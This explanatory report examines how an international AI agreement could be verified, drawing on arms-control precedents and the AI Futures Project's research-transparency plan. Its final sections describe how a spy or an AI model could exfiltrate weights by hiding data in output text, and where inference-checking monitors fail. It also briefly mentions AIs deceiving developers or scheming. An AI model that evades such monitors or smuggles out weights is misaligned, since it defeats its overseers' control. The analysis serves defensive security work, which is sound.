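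*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at four- to fivefold a year for two families of models, with an uncertainty range from no improvement to tenfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold for modern models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, gives a much higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

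Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gundlach's figure excludes gains from using more data or a different size of model. MIRI includes post-training and tracks the least training compute that any model has needed so far to reach a given ability. This is close to what a verifier needs to know, which is how soon a known dangerous ability can be reached with little compute. But it measures how fast others catch up with the most advanced models, which may be improving at a different rate. Distillation can also skew estimates, because a distilled model looks efficient if the compute used to train its teacher isn't counted. *A Rosetta Stone* excludes distilled models for this kind of reason.

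*The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of published estimates for how fast training efficiency improves, from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The choice of figure makes a huge difference to an agreement. Suppose that training a certain dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s today. After two years, the same job would take about 11,000 if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, but at 60-fold it would take 28, which would fit in a small room. The paper points out that governments would have to lower the limit on training runs as efficiency improved.

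Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress also affects forecasts of AI doing AI research. Tadepalli modelled whether such research could keep accelerating with no additional chips or people, and it did in 49% of his simulations. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. A government that could read its rival's research could estimate this rate better than one that could only count chips.

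### How much of the gain needs large compute

A stolen insight is worth less to a thief with few chips if its benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the benefits of various innovations grow with scale by training small models with and without them. Most innovations modestly reduced the compute needed, regardless of scale. But the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the older design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The researchers extended that trend to the training runs of 2023 to get the 350-fold figure.

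The paper attributes a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the progress it reconstructs from 2012 to 2023, in logarithmic terms. The total gain is about 3,360-fold for a developer at the 2023 scale, but perhaps only 20-fold for someone using very little compute.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit the damage from leaks by controlling chips, but it rests on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights, and frontier models have thousands of times more. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out some of the insights a thief would most want now, those behind reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

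*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) also finds that compute matters most at the frontier. It compared 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models, whose training compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period. Progress shared across the industry made training 7.5 times more efficient between the first and last parts of the period, or very roughly 3.5 times a year.

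The study also found that some companies consistently got up to 61 times as much from their chips as others. This advantage mattered most for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and the companies' own techniques contributed about as much as shared progress did. Such secrets would help a group with limited chips more than a company already at the frontier, so they could matter to a hidden project. But the study leaves out reasoning models and relies on outside estimates of compute for many of the large commercial models. The 61-fold figure also reflects good data and help from stronger models, as well as algorithms.

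Developers may also need far fewer chips to discover an insight than to benefit from it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that half could have been developed with no more than eight H100s. This count gives small and major improvements equal weight, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test. Still, a cap on compute would probably not stop researchers from finding new ideas, and a small team might find one that only a much larger developer could fully exploit.

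### How long an insight stays exclusive

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years. Evidence on how long these advantages last is thin and consists mostly of individual cases, two of which Epoch AI describes. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

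In both cases, rivals could see from the product that the goal was achievable, which is often enough to make them pursue it seriously. A secret that shows in a product may therefore last only months even if nobody steals it. Such cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because an invisible training trick could stay exclusive for years without outsiders knowing it existed. Mertens and colleagues found lasting differences between companies, which suggests that some know-how does spread slowly.

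An Epoch AI author points out that a company which learned a competitor's methods on release day would still lag behind, because it would need perhaps three months to train a new model while the competitor kept improving its own. The company with more compute can also copy its rivals, so copying does little to close a large gap in compute. He therefore doubts that copying could make up for having a tenth as many chips as a rival, though he admits that the evidence is limited.

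How long an insight stays useful also depends on how fast the field moves. If an agreement slowed research in both countries, new ideas would replace old ones less often, and a stolen insight could stay useful for longer.

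## Why inspection and secrecy conflict, and how earlier treaties handled it

A government that fully complies with an agreement may still bar foreign inspectors from its laboratories to protect its research insights. Its rival then cannot tell whether it is protecting secrets or hiding a violation. Negotiators faced this problem long before AI, in talks over battleships, missiles and biological weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control.

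The political scientists Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals spend money on weapons when they could save it by negotiating the outcome the weapons would have produced. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, since a state that wanted to prove its compliance could let the other side's inspectors in. They argue that states refuse because inspectors would also see other things, such as the weak points in a base's defences.

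### A model of inspection

The model has two states, a host that may arm and a verifier that may monitor it. They bargain over a dispute in repeated rounds. In each round, the verifier either offers a settlement or takes costly action, such as war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. If the verifier makes an offer, the host decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest secretly in new weapons. The investment costs money and may take several rounds to succeed, but both states know when it does.

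Before the next round, the verifier may discover an investment that has not yet succeeded. Spies and satellites give it some chance of doing so without the host's help, and inspections raise that chance. Monitoring can miss cheating but never produces a false alarm. Anything else the verifier learns may improve its position in a war or an arms race, but cannot improve the host's.

Without a deal, the host arms, and the verifier either tolerates this or responds at great cost. A deal saves both sides money, and the verifier can use the saving to reward the host for complying. If the host admits no inspectors, a deal is possible when

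δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the saving, λ is the chance that an investment succeeds within one round, and τ is the chance that the verifier detects an investment that has not succeeded. G is how much better off a newly armed host would be than a host under punishment, k is the cost of investing, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the next round's payoffs. The left side is the most the host can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. A higher τ raises the expected loss, so for any given expected gain there is a minimum chance of detection that deters the host from cheating.

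If inspectors learn too much, the inspecting country will do better by abandoning the deal and exploiting what it has learned. The host country can foresee this and will refuse that much access. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if inspectors can detect cheating with no more access than the host can safely give.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a host would gain 60 units from a forbidden project if it went undetected and lose 40 if the verifier caught it. The host stops gaining on average from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 60%. Intelligence gathering alone gives the verifier a 20% chance, and reading each tenth of the host's files adds 8 percentage points, so the verifier needs to read half of them. The verifier also gains secrets worth 5 units from each tenth and would lose 30 units if the deal collapsed, so the host can safely open up to six tenths.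 A deal is possible because this is more than the half the verifier needs.

If each tenth of the files held secrets worth 10 units, the host could open only three tenths, and no deal would be possible. Better intelligence might make a deal possible. If the verifier had a 50% chance of detection without any access, and each tenth of the files added 5 percentage points, it would need to read only two tenths.

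| Invented case | Access the verifier needs | Access the host can safely give | Room for a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets of moderate value | 50% | 60% | Yes |
| Secrets worth twice as much | 50% | 30% | No |
| Secrets worth twice as much, better intelligence | 20% | 30% | Yes |

In this model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. The monitoring would not have to be perfect. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China can.

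### The historical evidence for the model

After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors. American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to conceal serious weapons work, and to question the security office that had hidden earlier programmes. But that office also guarded Saddam, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the latest request for access would endanger the regime.

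Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so countries could check compliance through spies and newspapers. Limiting military aircraft would have required inspectors to enter factories, because a plant that made civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain resisted such inspections partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material had become.

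In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", but their own government then concluded that it could not accept such inspections at home. The two countries' 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower inspection. The Americans had devised a sensor for the gate of a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their military's objections to inspection mostly protected its own inefficiency.

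These cases show that governments worried about the trade-off, but they are weaker evidence that it decided the outcome. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody has measured how much of that spending the trade-off caused. The Soviet reassessment also followed a change of leader. According to *Enemies in Agreement*, New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book on such changes, uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics can itself make arms control possible. States have also managed arms control in tense periods as well as calmer ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a national security publication.

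### Proving that something is not happening

Harack, Trager and colleagues apply the trade-off to AI in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They argue that its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond compliance, and how much the verifier can find out by itself. If the verifier's spies already know everything an inspection would expose, the host gives up no further secrets by allowing it.

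One of their examples is the location of chips. A verifier would like to compare a declared list of chips with what is in the datacentres, but a military that relies on its chips will not want an enemy to know where to attack them. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment. They also think special hardware could let a verifier monitor chips without learning exactly where they are.

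Most limits on AI pose a harder problem because they are promises not to do something. A host can demonstrate a capability it has, but to prove that it lacks one, it has to help the verifier rule out every place where the capability might be. Even if it gives a convincing account of what one research team does, it cannot easily show that no other team exists.

Inspectors have some ways around this. States can declare their sites, which gives inspectors claims to check, while intelligence agencies look for anything missing from the declarations. If the forbidden activity needs a scarce input, inspectors can also track how it is used. Suppose a country has a million known chips and inspectors can establish what 990,000 of them are used for. A hidden project could be using at most 10,000 of the known chips, plus any the country made or bought in secret.

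Nobody can do the same calculation for algorithmic insights, because nobody knows the total from which to subtract the declared ones. Harack and colleagues think that governing algorithms would require controls on the people who know them, and that monitoring those people is probably infeasible. They are much more hopeful about computation, and expect that with a few years of serious work, states could verify rules about what datacentres do, even if developers could split training among many small sites and algorithms improved quickly. A promise not to run large undeclared computations is therefore much easier to check than a promise not to pursue a certain idea.

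The verifier would still need the host's help, because a satellite can show roughly how large a datacentre is but not what its chips are computing. In this respect, datacentres are more like the aircraft factories of the 1930s than the battleships of that period.

### When the knowledge is the asset

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the host's secrets matter only if the deal breaks down. A map of a base's defences, for example, is of little use to a verifier that never attacks. But a verifier could immediately use an algorithmic insight in its own permitted models without breaking the agreement, so the host would lose part of its lead even if the deal never broke down.

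A deal is still possible. When two states inspect each other, each gains some of what the other loses, although the one that is behind gains more. The leader could ask for compensation, such as a larger share of the permitted chips. But it would probably allow less access than the model implies, because it would have to worry about a partner that complies as well as one that cheats.

Weapons and drug factories also involve secrets that a rival could copy, such as a warhead design or a method for growing microbes. It matters more whether an inspector has to see the secret to check the rule. An inspector can count warheads without seeing their design, or chips without seeing the code they run. But an inspector enforcing a rule against a certain kind of research has to look at the research itself, which is what the host most wants to hide. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between inspection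 and secrecy to be worse where other secrets share a site with the activity being limited. A host can sometimes move those secrets elsewhere, but this doesn't help when the research being inspected is itself the secret.

Several other assumptions in the model fit AI imperfectly:

- *Success is visible.* The model's host reveals a new weapon at once, because a known weapon strengthens its bargaining position. A government with a secret AI model might prefer to use it quietly, for example to speed up its own research.
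- *Arming is gradual.* One round of investment is unlikely to change much, so the verifier has time to respond. In AI, a single discovery could sharply cut the number of chips a hidden project needs.
- *There are no false alarms.* Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but that a high rate makes a deal harder to sustain, because compliance no longer protects the host from punishment. In AI, forbidden and permitted work may look alike. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a related dilemma, in which states want to restrain military competition over a technology without giving up its civilian uses.
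- *An open host is easy to read.* The model treats enough access as enough transparency, but a complete research log may be too long to read in time.

The model's assumption that a host gains nothing from what inspectors learn is probably too pessimistic for AI. The reasoning is that a host would already have disclosed anything that helped it, but a host cannot disclose a flaw it has not noticed. If foreign auditors found that an AI system was deceiving its own developers, the host would benefit from the inspection.

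### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* of a site in another member state. Because these sites can include factories and military bases that hold unrelated secrets, the treaty allows *managed access*. The host may cover or withhold sensitive items, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying.

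The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* allows as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the host country. The host can then dispute the boundary of the site, but it must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival. Even with the minimum notice, a host could therefore have five days before the search. Inspectors can meanwhile watch the exits and check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars. The team cannot include nationals of either the accusing state or the host.

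Inside, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products, which protects the recipe for anything else the plant makes. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exchange, it must allow as much access as it can and may not use secrecy to hide a breach. If the inspectors have doubts about something they can't see, the host might lift part of a cover or let them look into a room from the doorway.

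Nobody knows how well this would work against a determined cheat, because no state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention's inspections, has sent experts to Syria and elsewhere under other arrangements. It also trains for challenge inspections, and in May 2025 thirteen inspectors practised with live chemical agents in Slovakia. But many governments have neglected their preparations. Fifty-one had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but 28 years without a request suggest that governments are reluctant to ask for one.

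Random selection would transfer well to AI. Suppose a site has 100 server rooms and inspectors may choose ten to inspect. If one room houses a forbidden project, they have a 10% chance of picking it, but if the project fills ten rooms, they have a 67% chance of picking at least one. Inspectors could sample computing jobs in the same way. The method is much better at detecting a large training run than a small experiment, which suits an agreement that mainly limits large runs.

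Covering sensitive items during an inspection would work less well in an AI laboratory than in a chemical plant. Inspectors can learn a lot from a plant's pipes, tanks and samples with every computer off, but most of the evidence in an AI laboratory is on the computers. The lists of chemicals are also public, whereas a list of forbidden AI techniques might teach readers how to use them. Five days also gives someone plenty of time to delete files, or to carry them out past inspectors who are not allowed to search people.

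### Visits to biological laboratories

The closest precedent for inspecting a rival's research involves germ weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them but does not provide for inspections. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet researcher, defected to Britain with detailed evidence of a secret weapons programme. American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited their experts to visit. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) gives a first-hand account. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist, took part in all the visits in every country, so he knew the process unusually well but saw it from the British side.

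The visitors went to four institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations had given the staff time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing how germs spread through air, supposedly because of quarantine. At Koltsova, technicians admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's institute in Leningrad, officials said the milling machines inside sealed enclosures were for grinding salt.

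The three governments formalised the visits in September 1992. According to the joint statement in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time. The visitors would have unrestricted access and could take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as they respected commercial secrets. The governments asked a working group to consider visits to military sites, and American and British experts never got into the Russian ones.

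Under this agreement, American and British officials visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1999). An earlier answer, in Hansard (1994), gives five, perhaps because it includes the Leningrad institute, where American and British observers had joined a Russian inquiry in November 1992. Russian officials defined each site by its legal boundary, so at Berdsk and Omutninsk the visitors could see other suspect organisations at the same location only by giving up a visit somewhere else.

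Even so, the visitors found large production plants in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for equipment to fill weapons. Kelly considers these findings confirmation that the Soviet Union had violated the convention after 1975, though not direct proof. The visits could not establish whether Russia had since stopped.

Russian experts inspected American and British sites in return, including two that belonged to the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thought the visits unlikely to have harmed the company's commercial interests. But the hostile reaction from Pfizer, and later from its industry association, contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft protocol that would have added verification to the convention. AI companies would have better grounds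 than Pfizer did to fear that inspections would expose their trade secrets.

The visits ended because of obstruction and loss of interest. Rules that the governments discussed in 1994 limited each visit to two days and defined sites narrowly. The Americans and British gave confidential accounts of their past weapons programmes, but the Russian account fell well short of what they expected. Western leaders had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed. The Russian foreign minister sent a final letter in April 1996, and the American secretary of state did not answer it.

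Kelly concludes that limited access works only if the host cooperates closely, because otherwise each restriction adds to the suspicion. Soviet officials kept visitors out of rooms where they were hiding violations, while Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had suspended its programmes, and the refusals looked much the same from outside. An auditor who was not allowed to see an AI laboratory's training code would have just as much trouble telling whether the laboratory was hiding a violation.

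AI auditors would also find less physical evidence. A hardened building or an aerosol chamber is a strong clue to its purpose and hard to remove. The Russians could see that the equipment at a derelict American plant dated from the 1940s. By contrast, a server room that has run a forbidden training job looks like any other. Insiders might therefore matter even more than they did in the 1990s, when defectors told the visitors where to look and later confirmed that officials had deceived them.

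### Measuring a warhead without learning its design

The conflict is especially sharp in nuclear disarmament. If a state promises to dismantle a warhead, inspectors need to know that the object in the container is genuine, or the state could destroy a dummy and keep the weapon. But ordinary measurements good enough to identify a warhead could also reveal its design. Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014) call this a paradox in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, since the inspectors have to become confident about an object while learning nothing about it.

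One solution is an *information barrier*, an instrument that takes the secret measurements and displays only a verdict, such as a green or red light. Both sides then have to trust the electronics. The host may worry that the instrument secretly stores the data, and the inspector may worry that the host has rigged the light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's earlier paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, argues that such barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder for either side to certify.

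Their alternative avoids recording the secret. It borrows from *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic technique for proving that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The inspector compares the warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead into an array of detectors, where some produce tiny bubbles. On their own, the bubbles would form a picture of the warhead, like an X-ray.

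Before the test, however, the host secretly loads the detectors with a negative of the reference warhead's picture. Suppose every detector should end with 5,000 bubbles, the maximum in a simulation in Glaser (2015). The host loads 2,000 bubbles where a genuine warhead would add 3,000, and 4,000 where it would add 1,000. A genuine warhead then brings all the detectors to about the same total, and the inspector sees a blank picture. A dummy of a different shape or material leaves some totals too high or too low.

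A dishonest host might instead load an array with the negative of the dummy. To prevent this, the host must prepare two arrays, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the reference warhead and which on the test item. A host that has tailored one array to the dummy therefore has a 50% chance of being caught in each round. Its chance of going undetected for five rounds is 1 in 32, and Glaser puts the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95%.

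The 2014 proposal, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, relied on calculations, which indicated that the test would reliably detect whether someone had removed material from the object. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports from later physical experiments that bubble detectors could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

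Another technique, in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), hides the object behind a filter. This reveals slightly more, because inspectors could work out the combined mass and isotopes (the varieties of each element) of the object and filter. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026), Kowitt, Moore and colleagues built a prototype information barrier from simple analogue parts that counts only neutrons in chosen energy ranges. They suggest that future treaties might use it.

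*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that any method that compares warheads with a reference is only as reliable as the reference. If the host presented a dummy as the reference warhead, identical dummies would pass every test. Inspectors therefore need an independent reason to believe that the reference is real.

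A warhead inspector can check whether one object matches another, but AI research seldom has a reference to compare against. An inspector of research has to determine whether anything in a changing body of work is forbidden, and new discoveries match nothing on file. The method could still help with narrower questions that have a fixed right answer, such as whether a datacentre ran the computation its owner declared. Cryptographers are adapting zero-knowledge proofs to AI for such checks.

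## Research open to everyone

The AI Futures Project proposes total research transparency, under which almost everything except the weights would be public while the research was going on. This would spare AI inspectors most of the difficulty that warhead inspectors face in working around a secret design.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says he wants how companies train models to be public and customers' conversations with chatbots to stay private. Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives a rough rule for research, which is that anyone could see what a company's researchers can see and run the experiments they can run. She likes the idea but calls it "a very tall order".

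### Separate sites for research and for customers

The design depends on keeping two kinds of datacentre apart. Research datacentres may train models and run experiments. Inference datacentres may run only finished models from an approved list, and they serve nearly all customers. Several companies' research datacentres would share one campus, where auditors and monitoring devices from both countries would check that every company logged its work. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains that the monitoring is meant to show the public and foreign governments what the American government can already see.

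Finished weights would go from the research site to the inference sites. Before any output left an inference datacentre, monitors would verify that it came from an approved model.

Research sites would have tighter rules because they contain everything needed to make a stronger model. AI systems doing AI research there could start an *intelligence explosion*, in which each generation of models speeds up work on the next. The AI Futures Project therefore sorts inference by risk:

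- *Extreme risk.* Models that do AI research need direct access to research chips, so they run inside the research datacentres, under special controls. Monitors confirm that the chips running them do nothing but inference.
- *High risk.* Some models help build robots, chips or chipmaking machines, or do research relevant to engineered pandemics. They run in inference datacentres, which must log what they do.
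- *Lower risk.* This covers most other uses, such as chatbots and work in medicine, law or architecture. Companies may run some of these models without keeping any record, but only models behind the frontier.

Guards would carry all the high-risk logs, and some of the lower-risk ones, to the research datacentres so that safety researchers could study them. Some customers' material would therefore be on the same site as the open research.

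### What anyone could read

Each research site would sort its information into three databases:

| Database | What goes into it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Weights, activations, some datasets and some training settings | No human, inside or outside the company |
| Transparent internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and the models' chains of thought | People on the site directly, and anyone else on request |
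| Transparent public | Whatever enters or leaves the site, and a log of what researchers do there | Everyone |

*Activations* are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. Training settings include how strongly each training step adjusts the weights. Even a company's own researchers could not look at the weights directly, though they could train and test the model.

Anyone could ask for anything in the transparent internal database, but outgoing data would be capped at about one megabyte a second. People would bid for that capacity in a continuous auction, and whatever the winner took out would also go into the public database, free for everyone else. If an American university paid for the code of a Chinese training run, a company in India could download it too.

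Under this pricing, a group that wanted a file might wait for somebody else to pay for it. A company with something to hide might buy up capacity for useless data to delay a request that worried it. Auditors on the site could still read the file, so the delay would affect the public more than the other government.

A reader could save capacity by asking an AI model on the site to search the database and write a report. A twenty-page report takes up about 60 kilobytes and would leave the site in less than a tenth of a second, while the records behind it might take up terabytes. But the reader would have to trust the model's choice of what to include.

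Outsiders could also buy chip time on the campus. They could run experiments on a model partway through its training, or watch its *loss curve*, a graph of how its errors fall during training. METR had to fix its questions in advance for the Frontier Risk Report, and OpenAI's assessors need the company's consent to widen their access. Under this design, a sceptical professor would need only the money, though that could still be a serious barrier, since a small nonprofit would be bidding against the world's richest companies.

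### From a Chinese experiment to a ban

One example in Plan A is set in 2031. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, quotes it at length. A Chinese company gets promising early results in *continual learning*, which would let a model go on learning at work from fairly small amounts of data. The story moves quickly from the discovery to the diplomacy, but the design implies a route between them:

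1. A researcher sends the code for the experiment to the research campus. The code crosses the site's boundary, so a copy goes into the public database.
2. The experiment runs under the monitoring devices of both states. The new weights go into the opaque database, and the code and results go into the transparent internal one.
3. The researcher requests a graph comparing the new method with the old. The graph leaves through the capped channel, and everyone gets it.
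4. A rival company's software, searching the day's records, flags the graph. The rival buys chip time on the campus and repeats the experiment.
5. American regulators read the code and both sets of results, and ask outside risk assessors what they think.

American auditors on the campus might notice even sooner. In the story, companies and nonprofits around the world pick up the result quickly, and a public argument begins. Continual learning would be worth a lot of money. But a model that gained new abilities after release would undermine its developer's safety case, which depends on studying the model before release. Hidden projects could use the method too.

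Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The Americans cannot order the Chinese company to stop, because each country regulates its own firms. The dispute reaches the President, who calls Xi. After some shouting and threats, Xi agrees to a ban on condition that the United States adopts one too, and the regulators work out the details.

The critical essay supports more public knowledge of how companies train AI, but objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such a dispute. Trade agreements include dispute settlement so that power alone does not decide everything. Plan A's last resort is for one state to destroy the other's AI chips and lose its own in return, and a government would want to know what steps come before that. A reply from the Plan A side argues that bargaining case by case, with the research visible, would still be better than the present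 situation, and invites better proposals. That is a fair defence of the example, but a government might still refuse to sign.

Kokotajlo expects the agreement to work more like a wartime alliance than a treaty that officials sign before going home. He told Rodriguez and Cox that hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, as American and Soviet staffs were during the Second World War, even while the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project.

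Regulators might also be slow. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper about a training dataset without enough detail for anyone to reconstruct its work. The responsible American agency has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time its talks with the Indian regulator make progress, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. A month later, tests suggest that the technique may make models more inclined to scheme. The agency takes another month to call the President, who is busy with other matters.

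Full access to the code would remove some of this difficulty, because nobody would have to rely on the paper. But the commenter's example was a dataset, and some datasets would be kept in the opaque database. The delays would also remain, and no ban can make people forget a method they have already read. Another commenter in the same discussion reports that one of Plan A's authors conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation, because transparency alone will not produce it.

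### How long a theft of weights would take

An *egress limit* is a cap on outgoing data. In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued that weights are such large files that a simple cap might stop a thief from copying them, even one who had taken over every server behind it. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, gives the example of a chip whose only cable carries at most 100 gigabytes a day. Someone with full control of the chip could still get out no more than that a day. Anthropic already uses egress limits to help secure advanced models, according to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*.

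An operator cannot set the cap on outgoing data below what it has to send out for ordinary business. *Text Compression* estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, nearly 12 times what the AI Futures Project would let out of a research datacentre. A busy inference datacentre therefore has to rely more on checking its output. A research site has no ordinary customers, so its cap can be lower.

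At one megabyte a second, copying a trillion-weight model that takes up 1 terabyte out of a research site would take 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days. A model ten times as large would take 116 days. If ten campuses held the same trillion-weight model and each had its own one-megabyte-a-second limit, thieves working together could copy it out in little more than a day.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes a much safer arrangement, in which copying an AI model's weights out over the network would take decades and guards would search people for storage devices as they came and went. The proposed cap alone would not make copying take that long. It would take 20 years only if a thief could use no more than about 0.16% of the channel.

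| Share of the channel available to a thief | Speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |
| 0.5% | 5 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years |
| 0.16% | 1.6 kilobytes a second | 20 years |
| 0.0125% | 1 kilobit a second | 250 years |

These times assume that the thief copies the file without compressing it first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that compressed weights would take less time to steal.

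The designers could lower the cap to 1 kilobit a second, but then only 10.8 megabytes a day could leave. That is about 1.8 million words for the whole world to share, which is too little for total research transparency.

Whether six years is long enough depends on how quickly models go out of date. At today's pace, a thief who needed six years would end up with an obsolete model. But a model from the start of Plan A's pause in the mid-2030s would still be close to the frontier when the pause ended, so slow leaks would matter more during the pause than they do now.

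### What publishing the traffic would have to add

The auction and the public log would make a crude theft very hard, because the thief would have to outbid everyone for 12 days and then explain a terabyte of meaningless data to anyone who looked. A careful thief, who could be a human spy or an AI model on the site, would hide the weights in traffic that seemed ordinary. The log would preserve that traffic but might not reveal what was in it, and if someone discovered the theft later, no one could get the data back.

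To get from 12 days to decades, monitors would therefore have to confirm that each item of outgoing data was what it was supposed to be before it left. They would also have to record which job and buyer each item came from, because a thief could spread a leak over several years and many accounts.

Such a check looks feasible for text that an AI model writes. A model picks each token partly at random, but a monitor that has the same model, request and random numbers can work out almost exactly what the model should have written. Text that differs from this might contain a hidden message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found that such checks could limit hidden data to 0.5% of the traffic or less, which would stretch a two-day theft to more than a year. A theft that would take 12 days over the research channel would take about six years. The method is meant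 to be one part of a larger security system.

A later paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), makes the check more practical. Monitors can apply it after every response, indefinitely, and still keep the overall chance of a false alarm low. In tests on four models, the check quickly caught attackers who did not know the random numbers. It failed to catch some better-informed attackers within 250 responses when they leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token.

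If everything leaving a research site were text of this kind, at four bytes a token, and a thief could hide 0.03 bits in each token, a little under a kilobyte would leak each second. Stealing the terabyte would then take about 34 years. So Alexander's "decades" is possible, but it depends on continuous checking as well as on the cap.

Much of the traffic would be harder to check, because researchers and outside buyers would also take out code, measurements and graphs. Someone who bought chip time would run their own program on a site that held the weights, and would choose the program's output. If monitors reran a program written to leak, it would produce the same output and pass. They would have to understand the program or restrict what it could do with the weights. Tight restrictions would rule out some of the experiments that make public access valuable, and the AI Futures Project has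 not shown how tight they should be.

### What a public log could still hide

The public log would be easy to store, because even at the full rate it would grow by only about 32 terabytes a year, which fits on a few hard disks. The difficulty is getting the research into it. If the AI models working on a campus wrote a tenth as much text as OpenAI's models produce, they would write 100 gigabytes a day, more than the 86.4 gigabytes that could leave. Most of the record would stay inside the site, and the public would see mainly what someone had thought to request. The records of a forbidden training run could remain there without any outsider reading them, so the agreement would still need auditors on the campus.

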